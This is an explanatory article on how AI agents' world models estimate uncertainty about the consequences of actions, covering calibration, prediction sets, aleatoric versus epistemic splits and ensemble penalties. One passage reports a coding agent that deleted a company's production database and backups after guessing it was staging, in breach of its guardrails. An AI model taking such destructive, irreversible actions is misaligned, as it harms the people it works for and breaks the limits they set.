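# Uncertainty estimates for AI agents' predictions of what their actions will do

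## What does it mean to put an error bound on a predicted consequence?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands, calling online services or moving a robot arm, and then reading the results. Most agents today have a language model at their core. Some also use a world model, which predicts the next state or observation from the current situation and a proposed action, so the agent can check the likely result before acting. Researchers attach uncertainty signals to these predictions, numbers that should rise when a prediction is likely to be wrong. They get these numbers mainly by comparing separately trained models, asking one model the same question many times, reading a model's internal activations, using the record of its past errors, and checking whether the situation resembles the training data.

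Error bounds are most needed when an action cannot be undone. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that make costly bookings, modify databases and issue irreversible commands, while most research on language model uncertainty still deals with single answers to single questions.

### Predicting before acting

*World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for agents that use websites. One model proposes several actions. A world model then writes a short description of the page each action would lead to, and a judge model gives each predicted outcome a confidence score and a reason. If every action scores low, the first model uses the judge's reasons to propose new ones. The score measures the judge's confidence that an action is good. If the world model's prediction is wrong, the judge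 can confidently approve a harmful action, so the system still needs a separate estimate of whether the prediction is correct.

Designers also have to decide whether a prediction only informs the agent or can block its actions. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) compares letting the agent consult the world model and then choose freely with using a gate that blocks risky actions and sends them back for revision. When the prediction is wrong, the gate either stops useful work or allows damage.

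A world model can be a simulator instead of a learned model. *DynaDrive-Bench* (2026), a test of driving agents in a simulated city, found that the agents rarely lacked information but often misjudged what a plan would do. To address this, it added a tool that runs up to four candidate plans to the end of the day in a copy of the city. The copy contains only what the agent could know, such as typical traffic and incidents already seen, so a new accident can still make the forecast wrong. Most of the work concerns learned models because few real companies or kitchens have a copy to experiment on.

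One kind of learned world model, the language world model, is a language model that writes out the predicted result of an action as text or code. An example is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, which takes the history of an interaction and the next action and writes what the environment would return, such as the output of a terminal command or the contents of the next phone screen. It covers seven kinds of environment. On the team's own benchmark, where a judge model compares each prediction with the real result, the larger version scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. Factual accuracy scored lowest of the five qualities graded.

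Other world models produce no output that a person could read. *LeWorldModel* (2026) turns a camera image into a latent state, an internal numerical summary of the situation, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. This takes much less computing than generating images. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning takes about 16 seconds per action with V-JEPA 2-AC, a model of the same family, compared with about four minutes when planning by generating images. However, a person cannot easily check whether the latent state has kept the fact that matters.

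Either kind can look further ahead by taking its own output as the next input. *ActField* (2026) describes how this works in latent models. The predictor uses the current latent state and the first action to produce a second latent state, then uses that state and the second action to produce a third, and so on. This chain of predicted steps is called a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon. The web agent above used a horizon of one, and *LeWorldModel* can plan only over short horizons.

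### The storage volumes

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its cloud storage bill. The agent finds some volumes with no recent activity, proposes to delete them, and predicts that nothing depends on them. But a monthly backup job, which last ran three weeks ago, keeps its files on one of those volumes. If the agent deletes the volumes, its prediction becomes a harmful misprediction, meaning a wrong prediction about consequences that leads the agent to do damage.

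The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a similar case from April 2026, in which a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and caused a 30-hour outage. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, where developers test changes. An agent's later account is weak evidence of what led to its action, but the guess it described is a consequence prediction, whether or not a separate world model produced it. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data. Railway employee Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that an agent often does not know the difference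 between production and staging, "or has a model of it that's wrong."

People who speak of a model's "confidence" or "error bars" may mean any of three things. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, separates them by whether the goal is ranking, calibration or coverage.

### A score, a probability and a set

An uncertainty score only has to rank riskier predictions above safer ones. A calibrated probability has to match observed frequencies: about a quarter of the predictions given a 25% chance of error should turn out wrong. A prediction set lists the outcomes that remain possible, with a guarantee about how often the list will include the actual outcome.

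The table below shows eight invented forecasts about deleting volumes, with the backup volume in row 5. In every row, the agent predicted that nothing would break. The second column gives the model's estimate of the chance that the prediction was wrong.

| Volume | Stated chance of error | Corrected chance of error | Prediction set, 80% coverage | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | nothing breaks, job fails, data lost | job fails |
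| 2 | 8% | 50% | nothing breaks, job fails, data lost | data lost |
| 3 | 7% | 50% | nothing breaks, job fails | nothing breaks |
| 4 | 6% | 50% | nothing breaks, job fails | nothing breaks |
| 5 (backup) | 5% | 25% | nothing breaks | job fails |
| 6 | 4% | 25% | nothing breaks | nothing breaks |
| 7 | 3% | 25% | nothing breaks | nothing breaks |
| 8 | 2% | 25% | nothing breaks | nothing breaks |

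The second column works well as a score, since two of the three wrong forecasts are at the top. As a probability it is far too low, averaging 5.5% when three of the eight forecasts, or 37.5%, were wrong. An engineer with a record of earlier forecasts might notice that those with a stated chance of 6% or more had failed half the time and the others a quarter of the time, and relabel them 50% and 25%. That gives the third column, which is calibrated on these eight cases but no longer distinguishes among rows 1 to 4. The engineer could go further and write 37.5% in every row. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that constant forecasts like this can be perfectly calibrated and still give no indication of which prediction to distrust.

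Only the fourth column contains error bounds. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the true outcome falls inside the set. Here it is seven out of eight, above the guaranteed 80%. Eight cases are too few to establish that guarantee, which comes from conformal prediction, a method that builds the sets from past errors and assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. A calibrated probability is close to a bound, since a 25% chance of error implies that "nothing breaks" is right three times in four. But calibration is usually measured on past data, without a guarantee for new cases.

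The one miss in the fourth column is the backup volume. The guarantee still holds, because it limits only how often the true outcome falls outside the set, not which cases are missed or how serious the misses are.

A confidence score can be useful without any guarantee. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language world model to predict what a machine-learning program will print, including error messages, without running it. The prediction matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 unseen programs from tasks the model had seen. The model's first output token names the type of error, or none, and the probability of that token serves as the confidence score. When the score falls below a threshold, the agent runs the program for real. This saved 30 to 40% of running time with results broadly as good as before. In one comparison, it also needed 19% less real execution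 than a gate that skipped runs at random, so the score was somewhat informative. The researchers chose the thresholds by trial and describe their use of the score as "not a formal confidence bound".

### How to measure a signal

Five measures recur in this literature. Except for rank correlation, the examples use the stated chances of error in the table of volumes.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
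|---|---|---|
| AUROC | The probability that a signal scores a random wrong prediction above a random correct one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | 3 wrong and 5 correct forecasts make 15 pairs; the wrong one scores higher in 13, so AUROC is 0.87 |
| Rank correlation | How closely the order by signal matches the order by size of error, from −1 to 1 | Signal ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 against error ranks 1, 2, 4, 3 give 0.8 |
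| Calibration | How closely stated chances match observed frequencies | Rows 1 to 4 average 7.5% but fail 50% of the time, a gap of 42.5 points |
| Recall | The share of wrong predictions that set off an alarm | An alarm at 7% or more catches 2 of 3, or 67% |
| False-alarm rate | The share of correct predictions that set off an alarm | The same alarm goes off for 1 of 5, or 20% |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the stated chances. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) computes it by counting pairs, as in the table. Dividing every stated chance by a hundred would leave it at 0.87. The corrected chances are better probabilities but score only 0.63 if ties count as half. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) lists a measure that instead depends on how high the chances are, the share of wrong answers given with confidence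 above some high level, such as 80%. All three wrong answers in the table of volumes are above that level.

Rank correlation suits errors that vary in size, such as the distance between a robot arm's predicted and actual positions. It also shows whether two sets of grades put items in the same order, even if one set is lower overall. The Qwen Team had three judge models grade the same world models. Some judges were consistently harsher than others, but the rank correlations between their grades ranged from 0.92 to 0.99.

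When errors are rare, most of a signal's alarms can be false even if its recall is high and its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose an agent considers 1,010 deletions, of which 10 would do damage, and a signal has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It raises 8 true alarms and 50 false ones, so about one alarm in seven is real. AUROC does not show this, so *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also reports a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct.

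Common uncertainty signals can perform poorly on real agents. Oh and colleagues tested three on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with users and databases in settings such as retail and telecoms, and found AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. The signals had to predict whether a whole task would fail, not whether a single forecast was wrong, and the two models tested, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, are no longer the strongest. The results also show why one measure is seldom enough. On the telecoms tasks, a signal based on token probabilities had a similar AUROC for GPT-4.1 (0.62) and Kimi-K2.5 (0.65), but its rank correlation was 0.21 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for Kimi-K2.5. Rank correlation with a yes-or-no result shrinks when one of the two results is rare, and Kimi-K2.5 completed 96.5% of those tasks, while GPT-4.1 completed about half.

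### What counts as an error

All these measures only work if someone has marked each prediction right or wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, traces unsafe decisions through several stages, and a prediction can fail at more than one of them.

The agent may start from a wrong state. In the storage example, the agent never queried the system that holds the backup schedule, so its picture of the volume is false before it predicts anything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to simulate text-based environments, give the everyday example of a closed drawer, whose contents are missing from the description of a room but still affect what happens next.

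The predicted observation can also be wrong, as when the model forecasts "volume deleted" and the terminal returns "permission denied". Someone still has to decide which differences count as errors. The judge in *Qwen-AgentWorld* requires an exact match for the contents of a file but accepts any plausible process number, since no simulator could guess the real one.

The third possibility is a wrong judgement of harm. The world model might correctly predict that next month's backup will fail, but the judge might rate that failure as a minor inconvenience. Some systems predict harm directly. *DreamGuard* (2026), for example, computes hazard scores from a predicted latent state before the agent acts. A low hazard score means that the model predicts little danger, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to be wrong.

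An uncertainty signal can track one of these errors closely and miss the others. When the agent deletes the backup volume, the terminal reports success. A language world model can predict that message almost word for word, so a signal trained on such messages will correctly show low uncertainty about the terminal's output. The observed prediction error, the gap between what the model predicted and what then happened, is almost zero at that step, even though the deletion causes damage a week later when the job runs.

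Wang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test. They call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant part of the decision, such as which plans are allowed, which ranks as safest, or which action the agent takes. A wrong timestamp in the predicted terminal output is not decision-critical, but omitting the backup job is, because an agent that knew of the job would have left the volume alone. They add that better calibration supports safer planning but does not prove that the planning is safer.

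## Can uncertainty from ignorance be separated from uncertainty from chance?

The forecast for the backup volume was wrong because the agent had never looked at the backup schedule. Other forecasts go wrong by chance. Suppose that copying a volume to cheaper storage fails one time in fifty because of unforeseeable network faults. Even an agent with complete information about the network could not tell whether the next copy would succeed. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from what the model has not learned, so that more data or information could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and remains however much the model learns.

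Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty from chance call for different responses. An agent that lacks knowledge should gather information before it acts, for instance by querying the backup scheduler. When the outcome depends on chance, more information will not help, but the agent can limit the harm by taking a snapshot before the copy, or decline to act if a failure would do lasting damage. An agent with only a single uncertainty score may waste queries on chance outcomes and take risks when a query could have settled the question.

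### Splitting a variance

For numerical forecasts, the standard method of separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires several models that each predict a mean and a variance. Suppose three models predict how long a backup job will run. Their means are 10, 12 and 20 minutes, and each model's variance is 4, or a standard deviation of 2 minutes.

To combine them, imagine picking one model at random and then drawing a run time from its forecast. The variance of the result is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean. For a model with mean μ and variance σ², the mean of the square is σ² + μ². Averaging over the models gives:

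total variance = mean(σ²) + mean(μ²) − (mean μ)²

The last two terms together are the variance of the models' means, so:

total variance = mean of the variances + variance of the means

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, call the mean of the variances the aleatoric estimate (uncertainty from chance) and the variance of the means the epistemic estimate (uncertainty from ignorance). Here the aleatoric estimate is 4. The three means average 14 and differ from it by −4, −2 and 6, so the epistemic estimate is (16 + 4 + 36) / 3, or about 18.7. Most of the uncertainty counts as ignorance, so the agent should look up earlier run times before scheduling anything soon after the job. If all three models had predicted 14 minutes with a variance of 22.7, the total would be the same, but all of it would count as chance, and the agent should leave a longer gap instead.

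### Splitting an entropy

Many consequences are categories, such as "job fails" or "nothing breaks". For these, entropy replaces variance. The entropy of a forecast is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. It is 0 bits when a model is certain and 1 bit when a yes-or-no outcome is a coin flip. The split has the same form as before:

entropy of the averaged forecast = average entropy of the models' forecasts + mutual information

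The epistemic part is the mutual information, which is the amount one would expect to learn about the outcome by finding out which model is right. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, credit this framework to Yarin Gal's 2016 thesis. The table shows three cases in which two models forecast whether a job will fail. In each case the average forecast is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit.

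| The two models' chances of failure | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 10% and 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0% and 100% | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Researchers disagree about how much ignorance the bottom row shows. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) explains that those who measure ignorance by disagreement between models see the maximum, while those who measure it by how many models remain plausible see almost none, because only two candidates are left. The second group considers ignorance greatest when every probability from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, but mutual information assigns that state only 0.28 bits. For an agent deciding whether to look first, the disagreement view seems more useful, since one observation could settle the forecast.

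In practice, estimates of uncertainty from chance (aleatoric) and from ignorance (epistemic) tend to rise and fall together. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, who tested a wide range of methods, including ensembles, and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though only the epistemic ones are meant to do that. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a model that has little information about a kind of job also has little information about how much its run time varies.

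### Why a language model's answers vary

Developers of agents often have only one language model and no access to its weights, so they sample it several times and look at how the answers vary. Several causes can produce the same variation.

| Cause | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the world | A copy sometimes fails because of network faults | Take a snapshot, or decline |
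| Ambiguous request | "Old volumes" could mean created long ago or long unused | Ask the user |
| Several acceptable wordings | "Nothing breaks" and "no service is affected" | Group answers by meaning |
| Missing knowledge | The model has not seen the backup schedule | Query the scheduler |

*Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model may know the answer and still give several valid responses. The question itself may also be ambiguous, and Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that this was true of 56% of the test questions in a large set of Google queries. For agents, a step in a task often has several valid next actions. Oh and colleagues list as an open problem how to tell whether an agent that is uncertain about a step lacks knowledge or has several good options.

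Some methods try to isolate ambiguity by clarifying the input. The model writes several versions of a request, each more specific than the original, and answers each one. The method attributes differences in answers between versions to ambiguity, and variation within a single version to missing knowledge.

In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing a model's answers under different clarifications of a request can give the wrong picture of how ambiguous the request is. Suppose the request is to delete "old" volumes, and the model forecasts "nothing breaks" under both readings of "old" because it lacks information about backups. The answers match, so the method misses the ambiguity. The method can also detect ambiguity that isn't there, when the model gives different answers to two clarifications that differ only in wording.

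Their alternative measures ambiguity without using answers. A language model generates the clarifications, the method groups those with the same meaning, and the entropy of the groups is the ambiguity score. If three of four clarifications take "old" to mean long unused and one takes it to mean created long ago, the score is 0.81 bits. On three benchmarks of text questions, questions about images and requests for database queries, this approach detected ambiguous inputs with an AUROC of 0.63, against 0.61 for methods that used answers. It used between 1/26 and 1/4 as many output tokens as those methods, and its scores correlated much less with estimates of missing knowledge. An AUROC of 0.63 is still weak, so an agent that relied on this score to decide when to ask its user a question would often decide wrongly.

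Detecting ambiguity can also improve error prediction. An error predictor that relies on total uncertainty will flag the answer to an ambiguous question as a likely mistake, even when the model has learned the relevant facts. To address this, the method in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) first predicts ambiguity, then uses the result either to choose between specialised error predictors or to adjust the uncertainty score.

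A developer with access to several language models could apply the entropy split directly, counting variation within each model as chance and disagreement between models as ignorance. Ambiguity can also distort this split. If one model always interprets "old" as created long ago and another always interprets it as long unused, their disagreement counts as ignorance even if both have every relevant fact about the volumes.

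Missing knowledge may also produce no variation in a model's answers. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that when all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning, nearly half were wrong in some datasets. They conclude that semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings, captures only aleatoric uncertainty. Nahum and colleagues instead class it among the methods that mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

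Ma and colleagues try to detect missing knowledge from the model's logits, the raw scores it computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so it loses their overall level, which may be lower on material the model saw little of in training. The researchers tested two models on questions where all of a model's sampled answers agreed. Semantic entropy is always zero on such questions, so its AUROC is 0.5, while the logit score's AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67.

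### What the model can read

A deeper objection is that the split depends on the model's inputs. Suppose one idle volume in twenty holds a monthly backup, and a group of world models receives data on each volume's recent activity but not the backup schedule. With enough training data, every model learns to predict a 5% chance that a job will fail. Their predictions are the same, so the mutual information is zero and the whole 0.29 bits of uncertainty counts as chance. But one query to the scheduler would show whether a job will fail. An agent that trusted the split would weigh the 5% risk instead of making that query, and might well go ahead.

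*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely used survey, called the two terms context-dependent for this reason. Adding the schedule to the models' inputs would generally lower the aleatoric part and raise the epistemic part, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. The model's form affects the split in the same way. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model that tracks more hidden variables can explain what a simpler one treats as noise.

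An agent's inputs change constantly. Oh and colleagues describe an agent's view of a database as partial, since the agent sees only what its tool calls return. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a chatbot that could ask a follow-up question. Its uncertainty is aleatoric if we consider only the conversation so far, because that uncertainty is irreducible, but epistemic if we include the option to ask, because asking could reduce it. The label therefore depends on whether the agent plans to keep asking. Tools can also return noisy results, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that inspecting the model cannot measure that noise.

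Uncertainty from ignorance can also persist however much more of the same training data is collected. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small constructed example. Applied to storage, suppose all the training records come from a staging environment, where deletions cause trouble at random, like coin flips. In production, the outcome depends entirely on one hidden setting that has no effect in staging. A forecast for production then carries 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it mutual information, because knowing the setting would determine the outcome. More staging records never reduce this uncertainty, but a single observation in production removes it.

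Young concludes that epistemic uncertainty can't be consistently defined both as mutual information and as the part of uncertainty that disappears with more training data. The proposed replacement divides uncertainty into three parts: chance, ignorance that more of the same data would remove, and ignorance that only data from elsewhere would remove. Mixing in a little data from elsewhere reduces ignorance slowly. If one record in a thousand came from production, a developer would need on the order of a thousand records to learn much about that setting. An agent can often learn about it faster with one well-chosen tool call.

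### Errors that every model shares

Suppose the backup job from the earlier example takes 40 minutes because the database has doubled in size, which none of the three models accounts for. The variance split describes only the spread around the average forecast of 14 minutes, so it doesn't include the 26-minute error in that forecast.

Jiménez and colleagues call this kind of systematic error "bias" and show that it can also distort the aleatoric estimate. A model usually learns its variance from its past errors. If the true variance is 4 but the model always predicts 5 minutes too low for large jobs, it will learn a variance of 4 + 25 = 29 for them, and most of its own error will look like chance.

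They demonstrate the problem with an ensemble of neural networks trained on noisy data from a curve. On the left, the curve oscillates quickly and the data has almost no noise. On the right, the curve is smooth and the data has a lot of noise. The training method favoured smooth functions, so the networks all missed the oscillations in the same way. On the left, where epistemic uncertainty should have been highest, the ensemble's estimate of it was low and its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high.

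Alamri and colleagues add the missing quantity as a third term, grounding, which measures the gap between the averaged forecast and the true probabilities. If a job has a 70% chance of failing, forecasts of 70% and 30% have the same entropy, but only the 70% forecast has zero grounding error. In an experiment with known probabilities, they trained networks of different sizes on 20,000 examples. The smallest networks, with one or two hidden units, were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data would not have reduced this excess uncertainty, so the usual definitions would class it as noise, but larger networks removed it. Computing the grounding term requires the true probabilities, which an agent does not have when it decides whether to act.

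The models may also lack the right categories. If none of them has a variable for backup jobs, no setting of their parameters can represent the danger. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the variables and model class are adequate, and treats it as a third kind of uncertainty.

### Is the split still worth making?

Some critics would drop the terms "aleatoric" (from chance) and "epistemic" (from ignorance). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that they cover too many different ideas, and that mutual information is only an estimate, sometimes a poor one, of how far uncertainty would fall in the long run. It proposes starting from the decision at hand and the loss from getting it wrong.

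Defenders of the split reply that the fault lies in particular formulas. According to Alamri and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Sale and colleagues argues that the split makes sense once its user states what may change, such as the amount of data, the inputs or the model class. On this view, the mistake in the backup example was to leave tool calls out of that statement. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) accepts Jiménez and colleagues' point that bias prevents a complete estimate of epistemic uncertainty overall, but argues that people can still trust such models locally if the models meet a condition called epistemic calibration.

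Kirchhof and colleagues criticize the terms but still find them useful for choosing which training examples to collect, provided that researchers define them and say what each estimate is for. They also describe systems that don't use the terms. These systems separately check whether an input is far from the training data and whether the model's probabilities are spread out, and either check can stop the prediction.

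*Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) recommends treating the source of uncertainty and the ability to reduce it as separate questions. An agent about to delete a volume can act on the answer to the second question. If a permitted query could change its forecast, it should run the query first, even if every model in its ensemble classifies the remaining risk as chance.

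## Does disagreement among several world models reveal prediction errors?

The three models that forecast a backup job's run time formed an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. Ensemble disagreement is the spread among their predictions for the same input, and it is the standard sign of ignorance in world models for robots. In two tests from 2026, higher disagreement usually accompanied larger errors. However, the disagreement in one test was far smaller than the errors. In the other test, one family of models showed disagreement that no longer rose and fell with the errors once the robot moved at random.

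### Building an ensemble

Training the same network five times in exactly the same way would produce five identical copies, so something has to differ between the runs. PETS, a planning method that Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, introduced, varies the data:

1. The developer records a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
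2. For each network, the developer draws a sample of the same size from this record, with replacement. Some transitions appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
3. Each network trains on its own sample, usually from its own random starting weights.
4. At planning time, every network receives the same state and action, and the planner compares their predictions.

Chua and colleagues found that five networks were enough in all their experiments. Each network predicts a variance as well as a mean, as the variance split requires. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) varies only the starting weights and the order of the training examples between networks.

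Training pushes every network towards the recorded outcomes, so the networks should disagree widely only where data was thin. If the record contains hundreds of backup jobs of 10 to 100 gigabytes, all five networks will predict nearly the same run time for a 50-gigabyte job. With no jobs near 2 terabytes in the record, one network might predict the run time of a 2-terabyte job by continuing the trend in a straight line, while another levels off. But all five might continue the same straight line and make the same error. They may also agree on a wrong prediction if the environment's dynamics change while its states still look familiar.

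### Measuring disagreement

For numerical predictions, the usual measure is the variance of the means from the variance split, or its square root, the standard deviation. Two alternatives are more sensitive to a single dissenting network. One is the largest distance between any network's prediction and the average. The other, which Kidambi and colleagues use, is the largest distance between any two predictions:

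disagreement = max over i, j of ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖

For categories such as "job fails" and "nothing breaks", the measure is the average divergence of each network's forecast pᵢ from the ensemble's average forecast p̄:

disagreement = average over i of Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / p̄)

This equals the mutual information from the entropy split, so forecasts of 10% and 90% again give 0.53 bits. Divergences also exist for numerical forecasts, and they are nonzero when two predictions have the same mean but different variances.

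### From average rewards to penalties

PETS does not penalize plans for disagreement among the five networks in its ensemble. The planner samples many candidate action sequences and simulates 20 trajectories for each, assigning each trajectory to one of the networks. It scores a sequence by averaging the predicted reward over its trajectories, so a plan that two networks score at 100 and three score at 0 ranks the same as one that all five score at 40. The planner then shifts the candidates towards those that scored best, carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, and plans again.

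Ignoring disagreement is riskier when an agent has to learn from recorded data alone, a setting called offline reinforcement learning. The agent learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, inside the world model. If the model overestimates the reward of some unfamiliar action, the policy will learn to take that action, and no new data will correct the mistake. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, address this by subtracting a penalty at every imagined step:

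penalised reward = r − λu

Here r is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets how much reward each unit of estimated error costs. The argument for this formula has three steps:

1. The gap between a policy's total reward in the model and in reality is a sum over steps. At each step, the model puts the agent in a somewhat wrong distribution of next states, whose value differs from that of the right one.
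2. This difference in value is at most c times the distance between the predicted and true distributions. If no step's reward exceeds r_max, then c = r_max / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the weight given to each later step relative to the one before.
3. If u is at least as large as that distance for every state and action, then with λ = γc the penalised total never exceeds the real one.

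A policy with a high penalised total is therefore sure to do well in the real environment. But the theoretical λ can make the penalty extremely conservative. With rewards of up to 1 per step and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, while the distance runs from 0 to 1. An error estimate of 0.02 would then subtract 1.98 from the step's reward, more than the largest reward possible. The guarantee also requires that u is never smaller than the true error, and nobody can compute such a u without knowing the real environment. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose λ by hand and set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for its own forecast. They tested disagreement between the networks as an alternative.

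Kidambi and colleagues use a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. When the largest distance between two networks' predictions exceeds the threshold, the imagined rollout enters a permanent state called HALT, which has a large negative reward. They prove a guarantee similar to MOPO's, provided that the model is accurate wherever disagreement stays below the threshold. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. For an action that cannot be undone, such as deleting a volume, a hard stop seems better because rewards predicted for later steps cannot offset the penalty.

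### An example of choosing λ

Suppose three world models predict the net saving, in dollars, from each of three actions on an idle storage volume. One model's training sample happened to include a few volumes that turned out to be in use, so it predicts a lower saving from deletion than the other two do. In the table, u is the largest distance between any model's prediction and the average of all three.

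| Action | Predictions | Average | u | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 90, 90, 30 | 70 | 40 | **70** | 30 | −1,130 |
| Move to cheaper storage | 48, 50, 52 | 50 | 2 | 50 | **48** | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With no penalty, the agent deletes the volume. With λ = 1, or any λ between about 0.53 and 25, it moves the volume to cheaper storage, which keeps the data. With λ = 30, it does nothing. These limits depend on the formula for disagreement. With the standard deviation, the lower limit would be 0.75.

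Now suppose that deletion would really destroy a backup and cost $5,000. The agent with λ = 1 avoids the loss, although its score of 30 for deletion is off by more than $5,000. λ would have to be about 127 for that score to be a true lower bound, and the agent would then never move a volume either. So disagreement can lead to the right choice if it ranks the actions correctly, but the score is a lower bound on the outcome only if the disagreement is also large enough.

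Choosing λ therefore requires some idea of how far disagreement understates the real error. Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ when u underestimates the error and a smaller one when u overestimates it. A developer can tell which applies only by comparing predictions with real outcomes, ideally in situations like those the agent will meet. Another way to choose λ would be to try out policies trained with different values, but offline learning exists largely to avoid such trials. In most world models, λ also has to convert units, because the networks disagree about quantities such as joint angles or speeds, which are not in the same units as the reward.

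### Evidence from models of physical state

Ensembles have worked best in simulated robots whose state is a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, PETS learned from an eighth of the data needed by Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method that had no world model. When Chua and colleagues compared types of model, ensembles of networks that predict a variance did best on every task except balancing a pole on a cart, and a single network that predicts only one outcome did worst. These results show that ensembles improve planning, but not whether the models disagree more when their predictions are less accurate.

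Yu and colleagues' comparison of penalties comes closer. They trained policies with no penalty or with a penalty based on disagreement, the largest predicted standard deviation, or the model's true error, which is available only when a simulator supplies the real outcome. One task resembled the recorded data. The other two required new behaviour. A half-cheetah recorded while running had to jump, and a four-legged "ant" recorded running straight ahead had to run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average total rewards.

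| Penalty | Half-cheetah, running | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| True error | 6,984 | 3,819 | not available |

On the familiar task, the estimated penalties made almost no difference. On the new tasks, policies without a penalty failed on average. On one of these, the jumping task, penalizing disagreement gave most of the improvement that penalizing the true error gave. MOPO could also make the ant run at 45 degrees, but not at 60 or 90, because those tasks were too far from the recorded data.

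Kidambi and colleagues found a similar benefit with an ensemble of four networks. Without the HALT state, performance on three of four simulated robots fell after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, which suggests that the policies had begun to exploit the model's errors. With the HALT state, learning was steady, and the reward in the imagined environment never rose far above the reward in the real one.

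*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides the most direct early evidence. It plots several uncertainty penalties against the model's true error on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, and the ensemble's variance followed the error most closely. The penalties also correlated better with the model's error than with the situation's distance from the training data. An agent needs estimates that track error because a model can be accurate in an unfamiliar situation and wrong in a familiar one.

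### Right order, wrong size

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) brought the penalty to real robots. Its world model, RWM-U, predicts the body readings of a four-legged robot, and the method subtracts the disagreement among five predictors from the imagined reward. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the model and tested both that copy and the released version, checking separately whether disagreement ranks errors correctly and whether its size matches theirs.

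Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of movement. Both disagreement and error tend to grow as a rollout gets longer, which could explain part of that correlation, so Singh compared disagreement with a count of steps. Disagreement ranked the errors better, both in the released model and in models that Singh trained and then tested on recordings not used in training. In the released model at 100 steps, disagreement also did better than the distance that the model predicts the robot's state will move, another signal already available from the rollout.

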